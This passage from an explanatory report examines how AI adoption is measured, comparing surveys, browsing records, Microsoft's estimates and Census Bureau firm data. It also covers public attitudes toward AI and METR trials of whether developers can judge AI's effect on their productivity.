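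Survey answers match usage records less well when researchers compare the two for the same person. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) covers 52 people who described their AI use and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named the role that AI played most often in their conversations. They tended to underestimate how often they used it as an "oracle", a source of answers to subjective personal questions. When an oracle role was among someone's top three actual uses, that person left it out or ranked it in their bottom three 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other roles. This is more likely to be because people don't remember a quick question about a quarrel with a friend as "using AI" than because they were embarrassed. Embarrassment could explain some of it, but they knew that they were about to hand over their histories.

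For a yes-or-no question such as "Have you ever used a chatbot?", forgetting a few conversations makes no difference. It matters more for frequency, and careless errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose 10 of every 100 adults use AI daily, and one person in ten gives the wrong answer, whichever group they belong to. One of the daily users says no, and nine of the 90 others say yes. The survey then finds 18 percent, nearly double the truth:

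$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 18$$

If 50 of the 100 used AI daily, the same carelessness would produce 45 + 5 = 50 percent, which is correct. Random errors push up the measured rate of any rare behaviour. This may partly explain why Pew's question about habits produced three times as many daily users as the Ipsos question about one week, since it's easier to be careless about a habit than about the last seven days.

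### Browsing records

Browser records don't depend on memory, but they contain only what people do in those browsers. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study by Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, and three colleagues. They collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public, all users of Google's Chrome browser. On average, AI sites made up 1 percent of the students' website visits and 0.44 percent of the public's.

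Those small percentages are shares of more than 14 million visits, or at least 160 per participant per day. At that rate, 1 percent is one or two AI visits a day and 0.44 percent is about five a week. Most of the students used AI far less than that, because a few heavy users accounted for most of the AI visits. Visits are also an awkward unit for comparing activities, since someone choosing a hotel may load 40 pages, while a half-hour conversation with a chatbot may add only one or two entries to the browser's history.

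The study missed phone apps and other browsers. McKinley and her colleagues measured AI's share of visits, and phone data would have added many social media and messaging visits as well as AI visits, so their figure could be too high or too low. If they had measured the share of people who use AI, the omissions could only have made the figure too low. They also asked the members of the public how often they used AI, and the answers correlated only moderately with the records. Some of that mismatch must come from the records, since someone who uses ChatGPT only on a phone could truthfully report using it often while the records showed no use.

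Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) does count people. Pew bought the browsing data of 900 adults for March 2025 and found that 13 percent had visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool. Seven months earlier, a third of adults had told Pew that they had used a chatbot. The difference doesn't mean that most of them exaggerated, because the survey asked whether they had ever used one, while the records covered a single month. The records also left out apps and any device, such as an office computer, that the person hadn't registered for tracking. These omissions make 13 percent too low an estimate of how many people used AI that month, let alone how many ever had.

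Far more people, 58 percent, ran at least one Google search that month that produced an AI summary.

Browsing studies can disagree with each other as much as surveys do. Pew found that pages mainly about AI, a category that includes chatbots, accounted for less than 0.05 percent of all visits, about a ninth of the Davis figure for the public. Pew couldn't read pages that require a login. It also pooled everyone's visits, so people who browse more counted for more, while the Davis researchers averaged each person's share.

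*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses a much larger set of records, which the measurement company Comscore collected from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. By the end of 2024, 16.3 percent of households had visited ChatGPT at least once, up from 9.3 percent a year earlier. The paper cites a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming from the second half of 2024, in which 33.7 percent of respondents said they had used generative AI outside work, about twice the 16.3 percent in the Comscore records.

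Blank and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because they had no data from phones, removed computers labelled as belonging to an employer, and counted only ChatGPT. Leaving out other chatbots probably mattered least. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026 and 49 percent used any chatbot, so a ChatGPT-only count would have missed about one chatbot user in ten. Counting households instead of people raises the figure, as it did in the Census Bureau's household survey. The missing phone data almost certainly lowers it by more, but 16.3 percent isn't strictly a lower bound on the share of *individuals* who had used AI.

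People also have to agree to be tracked, so browsing studies share the weakness of opt-in panels. The volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than everyone else, or they may just need the reward, and nobody can tell which from the records alone.

### Microsoft's estimate

Microsoft tries to correct for phones and for people who don't use Windows. It estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. They start with Windows computers that send usage data to Microsoft, find the share of users who visit an AI tool, and scale it up to the population aged 15 to 64:

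$$\text{AI user share} = \text{share of Microsoft users who use AI} \times \text{share of people with a desktop device} \times \text{mobile factor}$$

Microsoft's figures leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes a month of computer activity of any kind that Microsoft tracks, not just AI use. Among the people who remain, a single visit to any of 19 AI tools is enough to count as a user, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. The 31.3 percent counted as users can therefore include people who rarely use AI.

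The rule therefore raises the estimate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Windows users, 200 barely use their computers. Ten of those 200 visit a chatbot, and so do 240 of the other 800. The share is 25 percent among all 1,000 but 30 percent without the 200. The higher figure is a sensible correction if those 200 people mostly browse on their phones, where they may well use AI. If they hardly go online at all, it overstates AI use.

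The adjustment for phones is the shakiest part. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their internet use. If people use AI on their phones more than that, the estimate is too low, and if they mostly use it at a desk, it's too high. They then have to avoid counting people twice. Suppose 20 percent of the population use AI on a computer and 15 percent on a phone. If using one says nothing about using the other, 3 percent do both, and the total is

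$$20 + 15 - (0.20 \times 15) = 32\ \text{percent}$$

Someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop is more likely than average to have it on their phone. If 10 percent did both, the total would be 25 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this correlation and expect it to make their estimate slightly too high.

Users can also refuse to send data to Microsoft. For countries where unusually many refuse, including parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues blend the local figure with the global average, which lowers the estimates for high-use countries and raises them for low-use ones. In a later study of American counties, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) concede that Microsoft's users may differ from everyone else and that the adjustments only partly correct for this.

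Some of these errors push Microsoft's estimate up and others could push it either way, yet it is far below the survey figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 57.9 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the same quarter. If browsing studies found fewer users than surveys only because they miss phones, an estimate that adjusts for phones should be much closer to the survey figures. Microsoft's adjustment may be too small. Survey respondents may also be counting embedded AI, which records of chatbot visits would miss, or chatbots they last used long ago. To measure how much each cause contributes to the 27-point gap, researchers would have to track every device owned by a random sample of people and ask the same people about their AI use, and none of these studies did that.

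The two sources agree more closely on growth than on the level of use. Microsoft's estimate rose three points from the end of 2025 to early 2026, according to its report *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, and the estimate from the survey by Bick and his colleagues rose two. A method that misses the same kinds of people each time can still show whether use is rising, even when its estimate of the level is wrong.

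### What a chatbot company can see

OpenAI can see all use of ChatGPT, on both phones and computers. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study by the economist David Deming and colleagues of nearly a million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers used a language model to sort the messages by purpose and checked its classifications against those of human readers. Work and personal messages were about equal in number in June 2024, but a year later nearly three quarters were personal.

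The study covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it leaves out people whose employer pays for a business version and must understate the share of use that is for work. It also counts messages, so one person who chats all evening counts for more than several who each ask a single question. The share of messages that are for work may have fallen only because personal messages grew faster, not because people used ChatGPT less at work.

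A provider's records cover only people who use its product. To turn OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users into an adoption rate, an analyst needs to know how many individuals they represent. To the extent that OpenAI is counting accounts, the figure counts a person with both a personal and a work account twice, and a couple who share a subscription only once. As a count of all AI users, it is also too low because it leaves out anyone who uses only Gemini or Claude.

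Adding up the providers' figures doesn't solve this. In Pew's February survey, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These figures total 116 percent, although only 49 percent of adults used any chatbot, so users averaged at least two each.

### Why so few firms seemed to use AI

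The widest gap was between business surveys and surveys of workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out to 1.2 million firms in rotation, is the main source on AI use by American companies. When it found that 5 to 7 percent of firms used AI, surveys of workers found that 35 to 40 percent used it on the job. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues, argues that most of the gap came from the Census Bureau's question. Another possible explanation was that employees were using chatbots without their employers' knowledge.

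From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A furniture maker whose marketing department wrote every advertisement with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. Official surveys in Europe ask about AI use for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, only 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 23 percent for accounting.

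In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question about businesses' AI use from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The rate had been climbing gradually until then, so nearly all of the jump must come from the new wording.

The size of the jump in different industries fits this explanation. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the measured rate rose by 159 percent in manufacturing but only 47 percent in professional services. A factory that uses AI in its offices isn't using it to produce goods, but a consultancy that writes reports with AI is using it to produce what it sells, so more consultancies would already have said yes to the old question.

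The St. Louis Fed's economists had expected a larger effect. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. From the American production rate of 7 percent in early 2025, the economists predicted that about 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose. The rate measured with the new question was half that. They suspect the question's format accounts for much of the shortfall. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, such as speech and image recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. The Bureau has itself found higher rates when it used longer lists. Allen adds that the Bureau designed its original question to capture significant use, and firms may still think a few employees' use of chatbots isn't worth reporting. The European ratio may also not apply to the United States.

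### Eighteen percent of firms, 78 percent of workers

Even with a perfect survey question, the share of firms using AI would differ from the share of workers those firms employ, because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. By the end of 2025, the Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at 18 percent. In November, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, and Allen reports that firms using AI employed about 78 percent of the labour force. The Atlanta figure is weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts 100 times as much as a firm with ten.

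A survey of firms and a survey of workers can give different figures for AI use and both be right. In an imaginary town with 100 firms, one is a hospital with 1,370 workers and the other 99 are shops with five workers each. The hospital and 17 of the shops use AI, so 18% of firms use it. Half the hospital's staff and everyone at those 17 shops use it themselves, which is about 41% of the town's workers.

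| | Firms | Workers | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 1,370 | 685 |
| Shops that use AI | 17 | 85 | 85 |
| Shops that don't | 82 | 410 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,865 | 770 |

The town's three rates of AI use differ even though everyone reported accurately. Eighteen of the 100 firms use AI, so the firm rate is 18 percent. Those 18 firms employ 1,455 of the town's 1,865 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 78 percent. And 770 workers, or 41 percent, use AI themselves, the same as the share of American workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI on the job.

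The real American economy is less lopsided than this town, and the 18 and 78 percent come from different surveys, so weighting can't take all the credit. Allen's figures on firm size allow a rough check. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms but provide only 26.6 percent of jobs. Suppose that every firm with 50 or more employees used AI. For the overall firm rate to be 18 percent, 13.7 percent of the smaller firms would have to use it too:

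$$0.95 \times 13.7 + 0.05 \times 100 = 18\ \text{percent of firms}$$

$$0.266 \times 13.7 + 0.734 \times 100 = 77\ \text{percent of workers}$$

Weighting by employment alone produces a rate of about 78 percent only if nearly every firm with 50 or more employees uses AI. If 60 percent of them did, the weighted rate would be 48 percent. Allen finds that the largest firms are the heaviest adopters in both surveys, and he attributes a considerable share of the gap to weighting. Other differences between the surveys must account for some of it.

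The surveys also differ in who answers them. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who are well placed to know what their firm does but may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. That would be social desirability bias in the opposite direction from the Chicago students'. In the Census Bureau's survey, about one in ten respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Allen doubts that secret use by employees is still a major reason for the gap, given how many executives now say their firms use AI.

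The 78 percent includes the half of the hospital's staff who never use AI, as well as workers at firms that use AI only for a task such as screening invoices. Allen treats it as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. It is weak evidence of how many of them find the tools useful.

Before the Census Bureau changed its question, researchers in several early papers took the 5 to 7 percent as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and tried to explain why workers had adopted it so much faster than their employers and what that meant for productivity. The St. Louis Fed's economists now call the disconnect "mostly illusory". That description is fair if it covers both the question's wording and the difference between counting firms and counting workers, since the new wording alone raised the rate only from 10 to 17 percent. More than four in five American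 firms still report no AI use, but about 57 percent of all firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census Bureau's rate gives a two-person roofing company the same weight as a national supermarket chain.

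## Why do people avoid AI, and what do skeptics doubt?

An adoption rate doesn't reveal why anyone stays away from AI. In its February 2026 survey, Pew asked people who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, report these answers:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
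| Lack of interest | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Worry about privacy | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Not knowing how | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Fear of other people's judgment | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Pew's survey doesn't support The Next Web's (2026) claim that the 60 percent is due to disinterest "rather than lack of access or technical ability". Pew asked about each reason separately, so non-users could give several, and access wasn't on the list. The percentages add up to 191 for major reasons, so the average non-user had nearly two major reasons. Since 83 percent gave lack of interest as a reason and 79 percent gave privacy, at least 62 percent gave both. More than half said that not knowing how to use a chatbot played some part.

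Accuracy is the only reason on the list that concerns how well chatbots work. Someone worried about privacy may think a chatbot would answer a medical question well and still not want to type in their symptoms. Some people also use chatbots without fully trusting them. In a Morning Consult poll from May 2026, 28 percent of adults had used a chatbot in the past week for information about a symptom or medication, but only 16 percent trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). At least 12 percent of adults must therefore have looked up this information without having that much trust in AI's accuracy.

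Pew's list of reasons didn't include "I tried one and it was no help" or any objection on behalf of other people. Someone who gave up chatbots to protect illustrators' jobs could only answer that they weren't interested or that none of the reasons applied.

### What lack of interest can mean

Two retired bookkeepers might both tell Pew that they aren't interested in chatbots. One might have used ChatGPT for a month, caught it getting tax thresholds wrong, and gone back to her reference books, while the other has never given chatbots a thought. Pew would record their answers identically, even though only the first bookkeeper's is a considered judgment about usefulness.

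There may be many people like him. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13 percent of adults, and 30 percent of those aged 65 and over, had heard nothing at all about chatbots. If none of them use chatbots, they make up about a quarter of all non-users and nearly 40 percent of non-users aged 65 and over. Those shares are upper limits, because some of these people may use Meta AI without knowing that it's a chatbot.

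The other non-users have at least heard of chatbots, and people can form a sensible view of a product without trying it, as many do with motorcycles. But it's harder to judge how useful a chatbot would be without trying one, and anyone who formed their view two years ago was judging a much weaker product.

Sixty-seven percent of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40 percent who said "not at all likely". Another 12 percent weren't sure, 16 percent said "somewhat likely", and only 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. If only that 5 percent started, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by 2 or 3 points in a year. Bick, Blandin and Deming measured a rise of about 4 points in a single quarter that spring, though their figure covers only adults under 65 and counts all generative AI. So some of the people who thought they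 were unlikely, or only somewhat likely, to start may have started anyway.

### Helped by chatbots, worried about AI

O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report for the Associated Press on workers who resist AI. The full headline also describes them as people who "smell their own extinction". Workers who don't need help doubt that AI is useful to them, but those who fear extinction may resist it without doubting its usefulness.

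Pew asked about both personal help and wider effects in February, but not of the same people:

| Question | Who answered | Positive | Neither or both | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots help or hurt how productive you are? | Chatbot users | 61% | 29% | 9% | not offered |
| What will AI's impact be on you over the next 20 years? | All adults | 23% | 27% | 31% | 19% |
| What will AI's impact be on society over the next 20 years? | All adults | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |

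Pew also reports the productivity answers as shares of all adults. Users make up 49 percent of adults, so the share who say that chatbots help their productivity is

$$0.49 \times 61 \approx 30\ \text{percent}$$

and about 5 percent say that chatbots hurt it. A skeptic could truthfully write that only three in ten Americans say chatbots make them more productive. Readers might then assume that the other seven had tried chatbots and been disappointed, when about five of the seven don't use them and never got the question. The 61 percent is probably too rosy in its own way, because anyone who found chatbots no help and stopped is no longer a user.

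Users were less enthusiastic about other effects. Forty-three percent said that chatbots help their creativity, while 22 percent said that chatbots hurt it. Slightly more users said that chatbots hurt their relationships with other people (15 percent) than said that chatbots help them (13 percent).

The question about society is about the future impact of all AI, not just chatbots. A copywriter who drafts twice as fast with ChatGPT, but expects it to put her and her colleagues out of work within five years, could truthfully tell Pew that chatbots help her a lot and that AI's impact will be very negative. In Pew's totals, 30 percent of adults say that chatbots help their productivity, and only 16 percent expect AI to be good for society. So at least 14 percent of adults, nearly half of those who say chatbots help them, don't expect AI to be good for society.

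Voters in a Fox News poll were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than on everyday life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that more voters thought AI hurts than helps, by 35 points on job creation and 15 points on the national economy, but by only 5 points on people's daily lives. Privacy was an exception, since it is a personal concern but had a gap of 50 points.

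Some pollsters combine usefulness and harm in one question. In an NBC News poll in early 2026, 57 percent of voters said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). The 57 percent might include people who doubt that AI is useful and consider it a toy that wastes electricity, but also people who expect it to cure diseases and wipe out office work.

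### Which benefits people doubt

Weinberg cites the Searchlight Institute's ratings as evidence that people doubt AI's usefulness, but these ratings have a similar problem. AI had a net rating of +8 percent, far below solar energy (+65) but well above cryptocurrency (−17). Most Americans don't have solar panels, so people evidently weren't rating technologies by how much they use them.

The Argument asked voters about specific benefits to society, which comes closer to measuring doubts about usefulness. It concluded, in a passage Weinberg quotes, that people "aren't really buying the bullish case for AI". These doubts are about what AI will do for the country, so they concern the external benefits counted in its social value more than what a chatbot is worth to its user.

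The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on 13 areas of life in two 2026 surveys, each of about 1,300 adults from a probability-based panel. The answers, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), varied widely by area. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, with 57 percent expecting AI to have a positive impact over the next ten years and 16 percent a negative one. Government services came next, with 24 percent positive and 31 percent negative, followed by education, with 29 and 40 percent. Expectations were worst for jobs (12 and 58 percent), children's safety online (11 and 61) and privacy (6 and 69).

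The three areas with the most favorable responses are ones where AI might be useful, and the three with the least favorable are ones where it might do damage. Some areas don't fit neatly into either group, and the Center asked about some in spring and others in summer. Still, people were much less pessimistic about AI's usefulness than about the damage it might do.

Some people who expect AI to do a lot of good also want the government to regulate it more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 43 percent of those who expect AI to have a very positive impact on the country think the government has done too little to regulate it.

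General ratings of AI vary so much between polls that any one of them is weak evidence. In the NBC News poll, 26 percent of voters viewed AI favourably and 46 percent negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that a July poll by the firm HarrisX found 56 percent favourable and 36 percent unfavourable. The gap remains among people who took a side, of whom 61 percent were favourable in the HarrisX poll and 36 percent in the NBC poll, so it can't be explained by more people taking a side in the HarrisX poll. HarrisX also found that 72 percent agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. That figure may be somewhat inflated, since people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, but it doesn't suggest that most voters think AI is useless.

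### Young people use AI most and expect the worst

If people avoided AI mainly because they disapproved of it, the age groups that use it most should be the most positive about it. Pew found something close to the reverse:

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative impact on society | Expect a positive impact on society | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
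| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Older people are more likely to say they don't know, which explains part of the age difference. Among those who gave a view, 52 percent of the under-30s and 44 percent of the over-65s expected a negative impact, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8.

Young people's feelings about AI have also worsened without much change in how often they use it. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. In a year, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22 to 31 percent, while excitement fell from 36 to 22 percent and hope from 27 to 18. About half used AI at least weekly. Weekly use rose four points according to the sponsor's press release, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), but Gallup treats use as statistically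 unchanged.

Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, thinks Gen Z's anger about AI may come from AI worsening the job prospects of entry-level workers, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). He points out that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest, as one would expect if job hunting were the cause.

But Gallup also found growing doubts about usefulness. The share who agreed that AI tools can help them work faster fell by 10 points to 56 percent, and the share who thought AI could help them learn faster fell by 7 points to 46 percent. These declines support the skeptics, although a majority still thought AI could help them work faster. Eight in ten also thought that using AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder later on, so a student could find a chatbot useful now and still expect to be worse off later for using it.

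The change also appears outside Gallup's youth survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. This was the largest rise in any age group.

### Why daily users are less alarmed

Among young people, those who use AI more feel better about it. In a Gallup survey, 18 percent of daily users said AI makes them angry, compared with 59 percent of those who never use it. Twenty-eight percent of daily users said it makes them anxious, compared with 60 percent of non-users. Non-users were 19 percent of the sample but more than a third of the angry people. Young people can therefore use AI more than their elders and be more negative about it overall, even though the heaviest users among them are fairly content.

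Gallup's *AI* reports a similar split among adults. Seventy-one percent of daily users of generative AI called it just the latest in a long line of technological advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Only 35 percent of those who never use it agreed, and most of the others in that group saw AI as a threat. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as AI use spreads.

That would be true if using AI changed people's minds, but the same gap can appear even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 100 students try a chatbot, of whom 60 already like AI and 40 resent it. Forty-five of those who like AI go on to use it daily, but only five of those who resent it do. Then 10 percent of daily users resent AI, compared with 70 percent of everyone else, though no student has changed their mind. People who find a chatbot annoying will also tend to stop using it, which takes them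 out of the daily group.

Other differences between users and non-users, such as income, could affect both use and attitudes. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults. The shares who expected AI to be good for them personally were 34 and 17 percent. A well-paid consultant may have more work that suits a chatbot and more savings to fall back on if things go wrong.

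Gallup's figures on other kinds of AI are weak evidence that self-selection matters. The gap between users and non-users was 36 points for generative AI, 27 for virtual assistants such as Siri, and only about 20 for smart devices and for apps that recommend films or products. Few people choose a film app because of their views on AI, so there is less reason to expect its users to be AI enthusiasts. But chatting with a program may also change people's views more than getting film recommendations does.

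Among young people who used AI every day, excitement about it fell by 18 points in a year and hope fell by 11. Using AI might still improve people's opinions while bad news about jobs worsens them by more. To find out, researchers would have to give some people access at random, or at least interview the same people before and after they start using it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, but has published the changes in their views only for the whole group, not for those who started using AI in between.

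Its surveys do show which attitudes go with use. Here heavy users are those who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users are those who didn't use it at all:

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| AI will be good for education | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
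| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users expect far more benefits than non-users do, but they are about as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. Their fears are milder, as 26 percent expect a *very* negative effect on jobs, compared with 41 percent of non-users. Even so, the pattern suggests that fear for jobs is not just another way of expressing doubt about usefulness, because it would then have fallen as steeply as the expected benefits rose.

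In Morning Consult's poll, by contrast, about two thirds of people who used AI several times a day supported having a data center nearby. They were only 18 percent of the sample, while Annenberg's heavy users were about a third of its sample, so they were perhaps a more devoted group. But Morning Consult also found much more support among the general public, 34 percent compared with Annenberg's 14, so the polls differ in more than how they define a heavy user.

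### Fearing AI because it works

Seventy-nine percent of Americans told Gallup that AI will reduce US jobs over the next ten years, and Quinnipiac University found that seven in ten expect job losses. A person who expects AI to replace accountants presumably thinks it can do at least some accounting, so predicting job losses is closer to saying that AI is useful than to saying that it is useless.

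Many people seem to find AI both powerful and alarming. In the University of Wisconsin's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 59 percent that it will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", so at least a quarter must have agreed with both statements.

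Voters' answers about human extinction are weak evidence of what they believe AI can do, because people may choose an alarming answer without having thought about it much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, which would imply that they think it is powerful. But more than nine in ten of them, or 25 percent of all voters, did not name AI as one of their two most important issues.

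Other fears depend less on AI working well. In Searchlight's survey, 35 percent named privacy among their concerns and 33 percent named misinformation, compared with 42 percent who named job losses. An app can leak personal data whether or not it is useful. The fear of misinformation partly depends on AI's ability, because a chatbot has to write convincingly to spread falsehoods but doesn't have to be accurate.

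People can fear that AI will take jobs and also be right to have a low opinion of it, because a tool can be good enough to replace workers and still serve customers worse. Suppose the only cable company in a town saves $45,000 a year by replacing a helpline worker who costs $50,000 with a chatbot that costs $5,000. The 3,000 customers who call the helpline would each have paid $20 a year to keep talking to a person, so together they lose service they value at $60,000 a year, but they can't switch to another cable company. The town as a whole is therefore $15,000 a year worse off, even if the worker finds an equally good job the next day.

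Much of the public seems to expect something like this. In the Gallup survey where 79 percent predicted fewer jobs, Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task covered in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Opinions of AI have improved on several of these tasks, mostly because more people now think it does about as well as a person.

Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April 2026, and that both gave their investment in AI as the reason. Someone who read that news could expect AI to lead to many job losses and still think it is useless.

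## Can people tell how useful AI is to them?

The argument that public skepticism shows AI has little value and the opposite argument, that public enthusiasm shows it has great value, both rely on people's own judgments of how much AI helps them. Researchers can test those judgments by comparing them with separate measurements of how much it helps.

### A scale for predicting use

Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes that a tool helps them, whether or not it does. The standard scale, from Fred Davis's 1989 article *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, asks workers how strongly they believe that a computer system would improve their job performance. Davis complained that most questionnaires of the time had no known relationship to whether people later used a system, and he designed his own to predict use.

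Researchers therefore tested the scale against use. *Technology Acceptance Model* reports that early studies asked people how much they used a system. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use of an email system instead. Neither test can show whether a system made anyone better at their job. People who believe that a herbal tea cures colds will drink more of it, so a questionnaire about that belief would predict how much they drink, but it wouldn't show whether the tea works.

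If people use AI more when they believe it is useful, then use and perceived usefulness are not fully independent evidence of its value, whether both are low or both are high.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known comparison of how useful people think AI is with its measured effect comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large public projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor,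 a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A task that takes 120 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

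The margin of error runs from 2 to 39 percent slower, so the slowdown may have been slight. But even if it was only 2 percent, the developers' estimate afterwards was off by 22 points.

They did each task only once, so they never saw whether the same task would have been faster with or without AI. They were also free not to use AI when they didn't expect it to help. If they had correctly judged whether AI would save time on each task, being allowed to use it could hardly have slowed them down, unless they preferred spending 143 minutes on a task to finishing it in 120 with more effort.

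Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. One participant wrote about the study in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. This developer could believe that AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier, but found that much harder to believe of newer models, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

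The trial is badly out of date as evidence of whether AI speeds up programmers today, but less so as evidence of whether people can tell if it does, because a better model doesn't give anyone a better sense of how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less time, with a margin of error from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

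Its main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

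Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, an average of 30 percent. She holds back three of those four because she can't face doing them by hand. The average saving on the seven tasks she submits is then

$$\frac{6 \times 10 + 1 \times 60}{7} \approx 17\ \text{percent}$$

so the trial would find little more than half of the true benefit. This reasoning does depend on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt that they do. METR also interviewed participants and came away thinking that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but the trial itself is only weak evidence of it.

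### Small savings that feel large

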